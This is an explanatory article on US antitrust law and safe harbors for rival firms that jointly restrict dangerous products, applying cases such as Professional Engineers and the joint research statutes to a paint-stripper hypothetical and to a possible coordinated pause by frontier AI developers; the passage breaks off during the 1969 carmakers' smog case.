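# Legal safe harbors that let competitors jointly restrict dangerous products

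## Why can rivals break the law by agreeing to hold back a dangerous product?

Antitrust law forbids rival companies to agree on prices or on how much they will sell. The ban ordinarily applies even when the companies want to protect the public. A safe harbor is a rule that removes or reduces antitrust liability for conduct that meets stated conditions, and some safe harbors let competitors restrict a dangerous product together. Interest in them has grown because developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have begun to talk about slowing down jointly. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal scholar Felstead (2026) describes an essay in which the developer Anthropic said it expected to pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. He warns that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

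The legal problem is much older than AI. In a hypothetical case, two companies, A and B, make nearly all the paint stripper sold in a region. Each sells a cheap stripper containing a solvent whose vapour can kill someone working in a closed room, and a safer one at a higher price. In January, A's managers read an accident report, decide that the risk of lawsuits outweighs the profit, and stop making the cheap product. B's managers read the same report in February and reach the same conclusion. Neither company has broken antitrust law.

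Suppose the two chief executives had instead met in January, each promised to stop selling the cans if the other did, and agreed on a date. The withdrawal would remove the same cans from the shelves and prevent the same deaths, but A and B may now face criminal charges, and their customers may sue for three times what the withdrawal cost them.

The difference comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute at the root of US antitrust law. Congress outlawed there every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and each of those words needs at least two parties. A company that stops selling on its own has made no contract and joined no conspiracy. (European law has a close counterpart in Article 101(1) of the EU's founding treaty, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, as Hua and Belfield (2021) explain in *AI & Antitrust*.)

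The law draws the line at agreement because competition checks a decision that one company makes alone. If A alone stops selling the cheap stripper, B or a newcomer can take its customers. If buyers still want the product and somebody believes it can be sold safely, it survives, and A loses business for having been too cautious. Once A and B have agreed to stop, neither has to fear losing customers to the other, and both profit from customers who used to buy the cheap stripper and must now buy the expensive one. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the executives met to save lives or to sell more of the expensive product, and they may have had both aims.

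### What counts as an agreement

Rivals can break antitrust law through an agreement that involves no written contract or even a handshake. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the crucial question as whether the companies acted from independent decision or from an agreement, "tacit or express". A tacit agreement is an understanding that the parties share but have never spelled out. In a market with few sellers, each one may also watch the others, foresee how they will react and end up behaving as they do without any agreement. This is called conscious parallelism, and it is lawful by itself.

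The case shows how similarly competitors can behave without a court inferring an agreement. Telephone subscribers sued four regional companies that they said controlled 90 percent or more of local service in the 48 contiguous states. All four had resisted the new competitors whom Congress had let onto their networks, and all four had stayed out of one another's territories. The subscribers also cited one chief executive's remark that competing in a neighbour's territory might turn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Court still ruled that the complaint should be dismissed before either side had to hand over documents. As the trial judge had observed, each company had its own reasons to fight off newcomers, so their similar behaviour did not suggest an agreement.

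To get past that stage, a plaintiff must set out enough facts to make an agreement plausible, though not necessarily probable. Later, both before and at trial, the plaintiff's evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. The justices had cost in mind when they required some showing at the outset. They cited a memorandum that put the exchange of evidence at as much as 90 percent of litigation costs, enough to push a defendant into settling a weak claim.

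Parallel conduct suggests an agreement when independent judgment would not readily explain it. Both sides in *Twombly* accepted one example: a complex and unprecedented change in pricing structure that several competitors make at the same time for no other discernible reason. The conduct of A and B is very different, because they stopped a month apart after reading the same accident report. If they had stopped on the same morning, with matching announcements, a week after a private meeting, and each had given up its most profitable line, a judge would probably let the suit go ahead.

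A company that fears losing customers will give up a profitable product only if it can count on its rivals to do the same. So it will want a firm commitment from them, notice of what they are doing, a way to check, and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In his earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he sees little antitrust concern if each AI developer decides for itself to pause under public pressure. He doubts that such a pause would achieve much.

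### How a court classifies the agreement

Every commercial contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read Section 1 as outlawing only unreasonable restraints. In *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the two main ways courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

A few kinds of restraint are illegal per se, meaning that a court presumes they are unreasonable without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Typically, only horizontal restraints, which are agreements between competitors, are in this group.

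Courts judge all other restraints under the rule of reason, a three-step factual inquiry into a restraint's actual effect on competition. First, the plaintiff must prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. If the plaintiff does, the defendants must show a procompetitive rationale. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could reasonably have achieved the same benefit through less anticompetitive means.

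The agreement between A and B is an output restriction, in which rivals agree to make, develop or sell less than each would alone. Antitrust law treats few kinds of agreement more harshly. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a plan by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, to cap the number of football games its member colleges could televise. The Court called the plan a limit on output and noted that judges ordinarily condemn such limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition. It made an exception and applied the rule of reason because college football cannot exist unless competing teams agree on rules, such as the size of the field and the number of players. The NCAA still lost, because the evidence showed that colleges free to sell their own rights would have televised many more games,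 and that the cap had raised the price networks paid.

A and B cannot use that exception, because each can make paint stripper without the other's help. Good intentions would not protect them either, since in the same opinion the Court called it settled that good motives do not make an otherwise anticompetitive practice lawful.

Felstead reads the opinion as offering a second way to avoid the per se rule, for arrangements with which judges have little experience. That would help an industry as new as frontier AI, but the opinion gives this reading little support. The Court said its decision did not rest on judges' inexperience. In a footnote, it accepted that inexperience is a reason for caution in extending per se rules, but added that restrictions on price and output are generally harmful enough to justify the per se rule without studying the particular industry.

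Suppose a small third maker, C, refuses to join and goes on selling the cheap product. A and B ask the solvent's only supplier to cut C off. They have now added a group boycott, which is an agreement among firms not to deal with a rival, supplier or customer, or to get others to refuse. Boycotts are harder to classify. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its members needed to compete. In the boycotts the Court had condemned per se, firms, often dominant ones, had joined to deny a competitor the supplies, customers or facilities it needed, with no plausible claim to be making the market work better. The plan to cut off C's solvent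 shares most of these features.

The importance of the classification is clearest in cases judged under the rule of reason. In October 2010 the federal government and several states sued American Express over contract terms that stopped shopkeepers from steering customers towards other cards. They won a seven-week trial, lost on appeal, and in June 2018 lost in the Supreme Court at the first of the rule's three steps. They had shown that shopkeepers paid higher fees, but not that the terms harmed the card market as a whole, where the number of transactions had grown. Under a per se rule the plaintiffs would not have had to prove harm to the market, and American Express could not have defended the terms by pointing to the rewards that the fees paid for.

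If A and B do reach the rule of reason, they should not expect to win quite so easily. American Express's agreements were with merchants, not with a rival card company, and the Court noted that it had found harm in cases about agreements between competitors without defining the market precisely. It also listed reduced output as one form of direct evidence of anticompetitive effects. An agreement to stop selling a product is meant to reduce output, so A and B would have supplied much of what the plaintiff must show at the first step. The dispute would then move to the second step, where the question is whether safety is the kind of justification a court will accept.

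Courts can also use a shorter analysis that falls between the two methods, the "quick look", for arrangements whose harm would be plain to anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics. Neither side can count on a court using it. *Antitrust Leading Case* (2021), a Harvard Law Review comment on a later dispute over the pay of college athletes, describes how the Supreme Court declined to apply the quick review sometimes given to joint ventures and approved the full rule of reason.

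### Who can sue, and what a loss costs

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce Section 1 in civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Under the U.S. Code's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* (2024), a corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both.

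State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of people living in their states. If they win, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires the court to award three times the total damage, plus costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. They can also enforce their own states' antitrust laws, and Felstead notes that a federal decision not to act does not bind them.

Most antitrust suits, though, come from private businesses and individuals. Anyone whose "business or property" is injured by a violation may sue, and the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024) entitles a successful plaintiff to three times their damages (known as treble damages), the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The provision does not give a winning defendant a similar right to fees. Plaintiffs have four years to sue from the time their claim arises.

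Return to A and B. Call the customers' proven loss D, and their legal costs and fees F. The judgment is then

3D + F.

If the customers who had to switch to the more expensive stripper prove that they overpaid by $40 million, and their costs and fees come to $10 million, the judgment is $130 million, which is three times the overpayment plus the costs and fees. The damages provision does not subtract the withdrawal's benefits to anyone else, including the people whose lives it saved.

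Antitrust defendants are also jointly liable, so the customers may collect the whole sum from either company. Suppose B, the smaller company, has a tenth of the two companies' sales, which makes its share of the harm $4 million by that measure. If A is bankrupt, or the customers prefer to pursue B, B can have to pay $130 million, more than thirty times its share.

B cannot then recover A's share of the damages from A. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981). A construction firm had sued one New Orleans concrete maker over an alleged price-fixing scheme, and the concrete maker asked the court to make three other producers share any damages it might owe. Lawyers call such sharing contribution. The justices unanimously refused because Congress had provided no right to it, and they said any change would have to come from Congress. They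 also reasoned that Congress intended treble damages to punish and deter wrongdoers rather than ease their burden.

The Court also reported that opponents of contribution favored the risk that one participant might pay for everyone. They argued that it made joining a conspiracy a game of "Russian roulette", which would deter price-fixers. But the Court acknowledged that severe penalties may also deter companies from legitimate agreements. Safety agreements face this problem. If B's lawyers put the chance of paying the entire judgment at only 5 percent, the expected cost is $6.5 million before legal fees, which is already more than B's whole share of the customers' loss. B may therefore decide not to sign even if it correctly believes the agreement is lawful.

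### How much a safe harbor can protect

Legal protections differ in how much of this exposure they remove. For B, they come in these degrees:

- Full immunity puts the agreement beyond the reach of the antitrust laws it covers, so B owes nothing under them.
- A defence leaves B open to suit, and B escapes only by proving that it met the conditions.
- A limit to single damages leaves the agreement open to challenge but cuts the multiple from 3D to D, here from $120 million to $40 million.
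- A guaranteed rule-of-reason test obliges the court to look at actual effects and justifications, after which B may still lose.
- A statement that an agency does not intend to sue tells B where that agency stands for now, and leaves state attorneys general and private plaintiffs free to go to court.

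## Can rivals defend a joint restriction by showing that it makes people safer?

Without a safe harbor, A and B would have to justify their agreement in court. Their obvious defence is that it saves lives, and they could probably prove it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), however, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges did not need to decide whether a similar defence offered by American engineers was true.

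### The engineers' ban on bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consultants who designed structures such as bridges, factories and office buildings. Its code of ethics, adopted in 1964, barred members from giving a prospective client any price information that would let the client compare engineers on cost. The client had to pick one engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee. If the two could not agree on a fee, the client could approach another engineer. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and withdraw if that failed.

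When the government sued in 1972, the Society admitted the essential facts and defended the ban as a safety measure. It argued that economical and efficient designs require expensive testing and calculation, and that engineers who must bid low to win work will skimp on both and specify whatever is quickest to design. It also argued that clients usually hire the lowest bidder regardless of skill, which in engineering endangers the public.

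The trial judge struck down the ban without determining whether bidding had led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the judge should have looked into that, and held that the judge did not need to. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that, despite its name, the rule of reason lets judges consider only how a restraint affects competition, not every reasonable argument for it.

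Under that test, the Society's defence counted against it. The Society argued that the ban protected the public by relieving engineers of the pressure to cut their fees. The Court reasoned that the ban could serve this purpose only if it tended to keep prices up, which was the harm the government alleged.

The Court accepted that price pressure may lead some suppliers to sell a defective product, that a client may sensibly put safety ahead of savings, and that an engineer may refuse to quote before understanding the job. Antitrust law allows clients and engineers to make those decisions individually. The Society relied heavily on the fact that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers by much the same method that the Society favoured. That argument failed because a buyer's right not to shop on price does not entitle sellers to agree to make that decision for every buyer.

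In the Court's view, Congress had already decided in favor of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. The Act assumes that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, because buyers can choose among offers. Even if there are exceptions, the Act's policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Exempting dangerous goods would amount to repealing the Act, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if badly made. An industry that believes it needs different treatment must ask Congress for it.

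Only five justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, thought the ban unlawful on the narrower ground that it went much too far, since it applied even when a client gave several engineers complete information about a project before asking for prices. Blackmun would have left open whether benefits other than increased competition could ever justify a profession's rule. For example, a medical association's minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors and still be worth having. The majority also said the Society could ask the trial court to allow a guideline aimed more closely at deceptively low bids.

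### Dressmakers, dentists and defence lawyers

The Court had already refused to hear a public-benefit defence in *Fashion Originators Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), a case about harm to livelihoods. The Guild's 176 clothing manufacturers refused to supply shops that sold cheap copies of their dresses. Shops had reason to fear losing these suppliers, who in 1936 sold more than 60 percent of the women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more. The Guild sent "shoppers" to inspect the stores, ran tribunals to decide what was a copy, audited its members' books and fined those who supplied an offending shop. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the threats.

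The Guild wanted to prove that its conduct was reasonable and necessary to protect manufacturers, workers, shops and consumers from design piracy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had rightly excluded this evidence. It added that even if copying were wrongful under every state's law, manufacturers could not combine to suppress it by restraining trade. Similarly, if C's cheap stripper breaks a safety law, A and B may report C to the authorities, but the violation does not entitle them to cut off C's supply of solvent.

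The Indiana Federation of Dentists defended a joint restriction on health grounds. Insurers had begun limiting payment to the least expensive adequate treatment, and they asked dentists for X-rays to check what patients needed. The Federation forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. The Federation argued that an X-ray alone is a poor basis for a diagnosis, so insurers would refuse to pay for care that patients needed.

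A unanimous Court rejected the argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). It applied the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, but still found the case easy. Like the engineers, the dentists claimed that customers who get the information they want will make unwise and even dangerous choices. They had no evidence that any patient had suffered. Insurers' clerks could not refuse a claim based on an X-ray and passed doubtful cases to licensed dentists. One of the Federation's founders had also said in a 1974 presentation that "the name of the game is money," which suggested that the dentists' motives were not purely medical.

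The lack of evidence makes the decision slightly less conclusive than it sounds. In its reply brief, the FTC told the Court it need not decide how antitrust law should treat claims about quality of care, because the dentists had offered no facts to support theirs. The Court ruled against the dentists on the law anyway. But when it turned to the evidence, it allowed that concern for patients might "under some circumstances" justify such a restraint. Defence lawyers can cite that phrase, though it comes just after the Court flatly rejected the same argument.

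In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the justices assumed that a joint restriction had done good. About 100 private lawyers handled most of the court appointments to defend poor people accused of less serious crimes in Washington, D.C. The city paid them $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work, under a ceiling set in 1970. In September 1983, about 90 percent of them stopped taking new cases until their pay went up. The courts nearly collapsed, and within two weeks the city raised the rate to $35.

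The FTC's administrative judge wanted to dismiss the complaint because there was "no harm done", reasoning that higher fees would attract more lawyers, who could give each client more time. The Commission disagreed and put the cost to the city at $4 million to $5 million a year. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that poor defendants now had better representation, and that the lawyers would not have got the increase without the boycott. It still condemned the boycott under the per se rule, saying that judges have no business assessing the "social utility or political wisdom" of price-fixing.

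A and B also profit from their agreement, so their case differs less than it seems from that of the lawyers, who were demanding more money for themselves. The Court did hold that the Constitution protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who refused to buy from white merchants in order to win equal treatment. But those residents were customers, who gained nothing from weaker competition among shops.

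The lawyers had also hoped their boycott would make the city legislate. Rivals may lobby together and publicise their cause, but the Court refused to protect the boycott itself. Otherwise, it warned, firms could excuse output restrictions as a way to "dramatize the plight of their industry and spur legislative action". The same objection would apply to companies that jointly stopped releasing a product until Congress agreed to regulate it.

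### A safety rule that survived

In *Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld without a trial a league by-law that barred one-eyed players. Gregory Neeld, who had lost an eye in a hockey game and wanted to go on playing professionally, had sued, calling the by-law a boycott by the clubs. The court found that the rule's main purpose and direct effect was safety, both for Neeld and for players who might meet him on his blind side, and that any effect on competition was minimal. Neeld had a mask designed to protect his good eye, but the judges said they would rule the same way even if it worked.

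They also thought it legitimate for the league to worry about injury lawsuits, citing a footnote in the engineers' case. The U.S. Supreme Court noted there that lower courts sometimes uphold marketing restrictions related to a product's safety. The restriction must have no anticompetitive effect, and it must be reasonably ancillary to "the seller's main purpose" of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. A and B also fear lawsuits, but they would struggle to use the footnote because they are taking a product off the market, while the league could exclude Neeld and put on just as many games. The Court's wording also suits one company that controls how its own goods are sold better than it suits two rivals making a pact.

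An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that helps a legitimate joint activity or transaction to work. The standard illustration is *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, an English case of 1711 in which a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. Without that promise, he could have opened a new shop next door and won back his old customers, so nobody would have paid much for the bakery. In 1898 William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, used this reasoning against a group of pipe manufacturers who argued that their agreed prices were reasonable. He held that a price agreement among competitors had to serve some legitimate transaction, even if the prices were reasonable.

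A restraint between rivals can also be ancillary. Felstead quotes a 1985 opinion by Judge Easterbrook, who wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". The case involved two retailers that had built stores side by side and agreed on which goods each would sell there.

Under the doctrine, it matters whether A and B are doing something together besides withdrawing a product. Suppose they open a training centre where decorators learn to use the solvent with proper ventilation, and they agree that neither will sell cans carrying the centre's mark to anyone who has not passed the course. The mark would mean little without that limit, so they have a good claim that the limit is ancillary. If they also agree to stop selling all other cheap stripper, the claim is much weaker, because the centre can run well without that promise.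 They also cannot call "protecting the public" their joint activity, since they would be doing it only by restricting sales.

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits on what colleges could give them. The NCAA argued that it deserved lenient treatment because it served the wider aims of higher education. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, relying on the cases of the engineers and the trial lawyers, and repeated that requests for special treatment should go to Congress.

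The NCAA did better with its argument that limits on pay might preserve a distinct product and so give viewers more choice. The lower courts had accepted that some fans like college sport because its players are not paid like professionals. Amateurism could therefore count as something customers want, but not as a social good in itself. The NCAA still had to show that each kind of limit served this purpose. It lost on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships, because it had not shown that fans would lose interest if athletes received them.

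Rivals can raise safety in the same way, as a claim about the market. If news of the deaths had scared homeowners away from every brand of paint stripper, A and B might argue that a joint safety rule would restore confidence and bring buyers back. Sales figures could support or refute that argument.

### Is there a real line between a better product and less competition?

If A and B agree to print on every can how fast its vapour becomes dangerous in a closed room, they clearly promote competition, because buyers can compare the two brands on safety and each company has a new reason to improve. The dentists did the opposite when they withheld information that their customers had asked for.

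The case is harder when buyers cannot tell a deadly can from a safe one. A careful manufacturer then has trouble charging more for a safer can, and the dangerous product may drive out the safe one because it is cheaper. A minimum safety standard could make that market work better, although it can also shut out competitors. A and B would still have to explain why a clear label, which restricts trade less, would not be enough. If buyers read the label and still choose the cheap can, A and B are left arguing that their customers choose badly, which is the argument the engineers lost.

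Calling a safety benefit a product improvement does not make it a valid defence. The engineers also said that their rule improved the product, and in a sense a carefully designed bridge is a better one, but they lost because the improvement depended on preventing clients from comparing prices. The Court's reasoning suggests asking whether the safety benefit would remain if the agreement had no effect on what customers could buy or what they paid. The benefit of the vapour label would remain, but the benefit of the withdrawal would not, because it comes entirely from customers being unable to get the cheap can.

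The distinction works worst when the victim is not the customer. Suppose the vapour seeps through a wall and kills a neighbour. The decorator who bought the can may not care enough about the neighbour to pay for a safer one, so A and B cannot say they are giving buyers what they want. The market gives the neighbour little protection, and the justifications courts accept mostly concern benefits to the market.

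### Catastrophic harm to outsiders

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the risks of frontier AI differ in kind from those of other products, because they are catastrophic, diffuse and borne largely by people who are not party to any transaction. A court might therefore view a monitored pause triggered by dangerous test results more favorably. But he does not expect judges to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

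In 1978, the Supreme Court expected competition to improve safety because buyers can choose among offers. It is fair to object that outsiders, who have bought nothing, have no such choice. But this objection will not be enough to distinguish AI from engineering. People who never hired an engineer drive over bridges, and the Court expressly mentioned harm to "the public at large" when it refused to make an exception for dangerous products.

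Rivals might still argue that their case differs because of the scale of the harm. After a bridge collapses, investigators can find the fault, victims can sue and clients can hire someone better, but a large enough catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the mistake. None of the Supreme Court's decisions on safety or social benefit involved a danger like that, so a lawyer could truthfully say that the question is new. But a company can easily claim that a risk is enormous, and a judge would find that claim very hard to check.

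*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, collects answers from unnamed antitrust experts on whether rival AI firms should get special protection if they agree to slow the release of new capabilities. One expert objected to any weighing of safety against lost competition, writing that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and that the enforcement agencies have neither the mandate nor the expertise to do it. The expert argued that if the agencies accepted safety as an excuse, they would soon have to consider other fashionable social and economic goals. Another contributor pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

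Several contributors thought the ordinary rule of reason could already allow genuine safety cooperation. That is plausible for shared testing or common warnings, which need not reduce what anyone sells. But to approve an agreement to delay a product on safety grounds, a judge would have to estimate the chance of a disaster and how far the delay reduced it, then compare the result with what customers lost by waiting. Much of the evidence would come from the companies that wanted the delay.

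Under current law, the objectors have the stronger argument. A and B, or an AI company, would have the best chance if they relied on the question that Blackmun wanted to leave undecided in 1978. But in 1990 both he and Rehnquist joined the part of the trial lawyers' decision that held social justifications irrelevant.

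## What do the joint research statutes protect?

In 1978 the Supreme Court told the National Society of Professional Engineers that an industry wanting different treatment under antitrust law must ask Congress for it. In 1984 Congress relaxed the antitrust rules for rivals that work together, but out of concern about foreign competition, not safety.

Federal antitrust policy was hostile to joint research among industrial firms through much of the 1960s and 1970s, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*. The Justice Department relaxed its position in its 1980 guidelines, but private plaintiffs could still sue for treble damages. Meanwhile, American manufacturers were becoming less competitive abroad. A November 1983 House report, quoted in *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001), said the American share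 of the world's new technology had fallen from about 75 percent to about 50 percent in a decade and warned that it might fall to 30 percent within another ten years. A second House report argued that joint research could reduce duplication and make better use of scarce technical staff. Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in October 1984.

Congress extended the National Cooperative Research Act to joint production in the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, finding that companies may have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation. In other words, Congress thought that much of this cooperation was already lawful and that companies mainly needed to be reassured of that.

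### How the protection works

The amended law is the U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. A joint venture qualifies if two or more parties work together on any of these activities:

- theoretical analysis, experiments or systematic study
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
- turning findings into prototypes or demonstrations
- producing a product, process or service, and testing connected with that production
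- collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information

Suppose A and B, the two paint-stripper makers, open a joint laboratory to measure how quickly the solvent's vapour builds up in a closed room and to look for a safer solvent. Their laboratory qualifies even though they make nearly all the stripper in the region, because the Act sets no limit on market share. Europe's safe harbor for joint research among competitors, by contrast, applies only up to a combined market share of 25 percent, as the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) notes in *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*.

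Under both federal and state antitrust laws, a court may not treat a qualifying venture as illegal per se. It must apply the rule of reason and consider effects on competition in research and development as well as in finished products. But Congress told courts to weigh the relevant factors "affecting competition", so the Act does not allow the defence that a restraint protects public safety, which the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers*.

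Under the Act, a winning plaintiff can recover costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. A defendant who substantially wins can recover them too, but only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. This gives a venture some protection against nuisance suits.

Ventures get the rule of reason and the fee provision automatically, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*. To limit damages as well, a member must tell both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who the parties are and what they plan to do, within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then has 30 days to publish a notice in the Federal Register, its official daily journal. Protection starts on publication, or after the 30 days if the government is late. To keep that protection, the venture must report any change of membership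 within 90 days.

After that, plaintiffs who sue over conduct within the scope of the notice can recover only their actual damages, plus interest, costs and fees. The same limit applies to suits by state attorneys general and to claims under state antitrust laws. If the Act covered the withdrawal of the cheap stripper, a valid notice would cut the judgment against A and B from $130 million to $50 million plus interest.

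Production ventures must meet two further conditions to get this limit. Their main production facilities must be in the United States or its territories. Any foreign company that belongs to the venture, or controls a member, must come from a country whose antitrust law treats American companies in such ventures at least as favorably as its own.

Filing a notice does not ask the agencies for approval, and they can still sue. Neither their response to the notice nor their silence can be used as evidence that the venture is lawful. The process can be quick. MLCommons, an association that develops benchmarks for AI systems, filed its first notice on September 15, 2020, and the government published it two weeks later. In August 2025 MLCommons reported 23 new members and one departure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production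 Act of 1993* (2025).

### What Congress left out

The Act's definition of a joint venture has eight exclusions. An excluded activity is not automatically illegal, but it loses the Act's protection, so a court may hold it illegal per se and award treble damages. The Act can therefore protect a venture's research without protecting other promises its members make to each other.

| Excluded activity | Exception |
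|---|---|
| Exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | The venture reasonably needs the information |
| Agreements restricting, requiring or otherwise involving a member's marketing, distribution or provision of any product, process or service | Members may share out what the venture makes, and may license or transfer intellectual property it develops |
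| Restricting or requiring the sale, licensing or sharing of things developed outside the venture, or a member's other research | The restriction is reasonably required to stop misuse of confidential information or of the venture's results |
| Dividing a market with a competitor | None |
| Exchanging information about production outside the venture | The venture reasonably needs the information |
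| Agreements restricting, requiring or otherwise involving production outside the venture | None |
| Using existing facilities for the venture's production | The facilities will make a new product or use a new technology |
| Restricting or requiring members' other activities, alone or together | The venture reasonably needs the restriction |

The marketing exclusion is the most damaging one for A and B. It applies to any agreement that restricts a member's sales of "any product", even one unrelated to the laboratory. Congress let ventures exchange sensitive information when their work reasonably requires it, but made no similar exception for limits on sales. Even if A and B proved that their research would be pointless unless both stopped selling the cheap cans, their promise to stop would fall outside the Act. If they promised to stop making the cans instead, the exclusion for outside production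 would apply, and it has no exception for necessity either.

The competitors might try to limit research rather than sales, with each promising not to develop any new stripper containing the solvent until the laboratory has finished its tests. Congress allowed limits on a member's other research only to protect confidential information and the venture's results. A could rely on the Act to stop B from using the laboratory's secret formula in a private project, but not to stop B from doing dangerous research of its own, however strong the safety case.

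Members have some freedom over the venture's own work. If the laboratory invents a new solvent, A and B can decide together how much of it the venture will make, and the exclusion for outside production does not apply. But neither can use the Act to hold the other to a promise not to make something similar alone.

The Act is most useful to A and B as a safer way to gather evidence. They can pay for one set of vapour tests, share the results and then decide separately whether to keep selling the cheap can. If both withdraw it, their situation is close to the lawful case in which each read the same accident report and acted on its own. They would be wise not to discuss their decisions at the laboratory, since the Act would not protect that conversation.

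AI developers face much the same division. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that well-drafted safety collaborations, such as testing one another's models for dangerous behaviour or pooling computing power for safety research, could fit the Act's broad definition of a joint venture. He also notes that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, and he proposes that Congress amend it. As the Act stands, a promise not to release a model would fall under the exclusion for restrictions on providing a product or service, and a promise not to train one would probably fall under the exclusion for restrictions on a member's other research.

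### Registrations and results

Companies have used the Act steadily, though less in recent years. *Collaborative R&D and the National Research Joint Venture Database* (Link 2021) counts 1,046 research joint ventures that registered between 1985 and 2012. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 1990–1999* show 662 filings under the Act over those ten fiscal years, with a peak of 109 in 1995. The *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2000–2009* show another 504, but half came in fiscal 2004, when Congress opened the Act to standards bodies, and no other year had more than 48. The *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2015–2024* show initial filings dropping from 32 in fiscal 2015 to 15 in fiscal 2024.

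The decline in filings after 1995 may have had causes other than a failure of the Act. Link and colleagues studied monthly filings from 1985 to 1998 and found that companies filed more when American firms were doing badly in world high-technology markets, and less when they were doing well. The American share of those markets rose from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998. Over roughly the same period, funding for the Advanced Technology Program, a federal programme that subsidised industrial research, fell from $512 million to $212 million. Link and colleagues concluded that these two changes may explain the drop in filings.

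They also looked for a lasting shift in companies' willingness to file, and considered three possible causes: Bill Clinton's election in 1992, the start of the subsidy programme, and the Act's 1993 extension to production. Their tests pointed to the subsidies, which suggests that money may have mattered more than the extra legal protection. However, companies may do research together without filing, so the figures do not measure how much joint research the Act caused.

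SEMATECH is the best-known venture to register under the joint research statutes. Fourteen American semiconductor companies formed it in 1987 to catch up with Japanese chipmakers, and the federal government contributed about $100 million a year until 1996. The members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing know-how with one another. SEMATECH soon put more of its effort into helping American suppliers improve the equipment that all the members bought.

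In a 1996 study, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chip companies and estimated that the consortium reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent. They took this as evidence that the companies had stopped duplicating one another's research, as Congress had hoped. Lower spending could also mean that rivals were competing less hard to innovate, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from total spending alone. American chipmakers did regain world market share in the early 1990s, but a trade agreement with Japan and Intel's success in microprocessors also helped.

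Economists have long worried that joint ventures could harm competition. *The Welfare Effects of the National Cooperative Research Act (NCRA) of 1984* (Liu, O'Reilly-Allen and Zantout, 2007) notes that they can save costs but can also be used to control an industry's output and raise prices. In two cases, one from before the Act, governments accused competing carmakers of using joint technical work to delay cleaner products.

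### The American carmakers and smog

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog over Los Angeles to cars. The American carmakers responded with a joint research programme run through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share pollution-control patents with one another royalty-free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association along with General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired since at least 1953 to avoid competing over pollution-control equipment.

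According to the complaint, the companies had agreed to install new equipment only on a date acceptable to all of them. One device sent polluting gases from the crankcase back into the engine to burn. The government alleged that the companies could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, and that some were willing to, but that they agreed to wait until 1963 to install it outside California.

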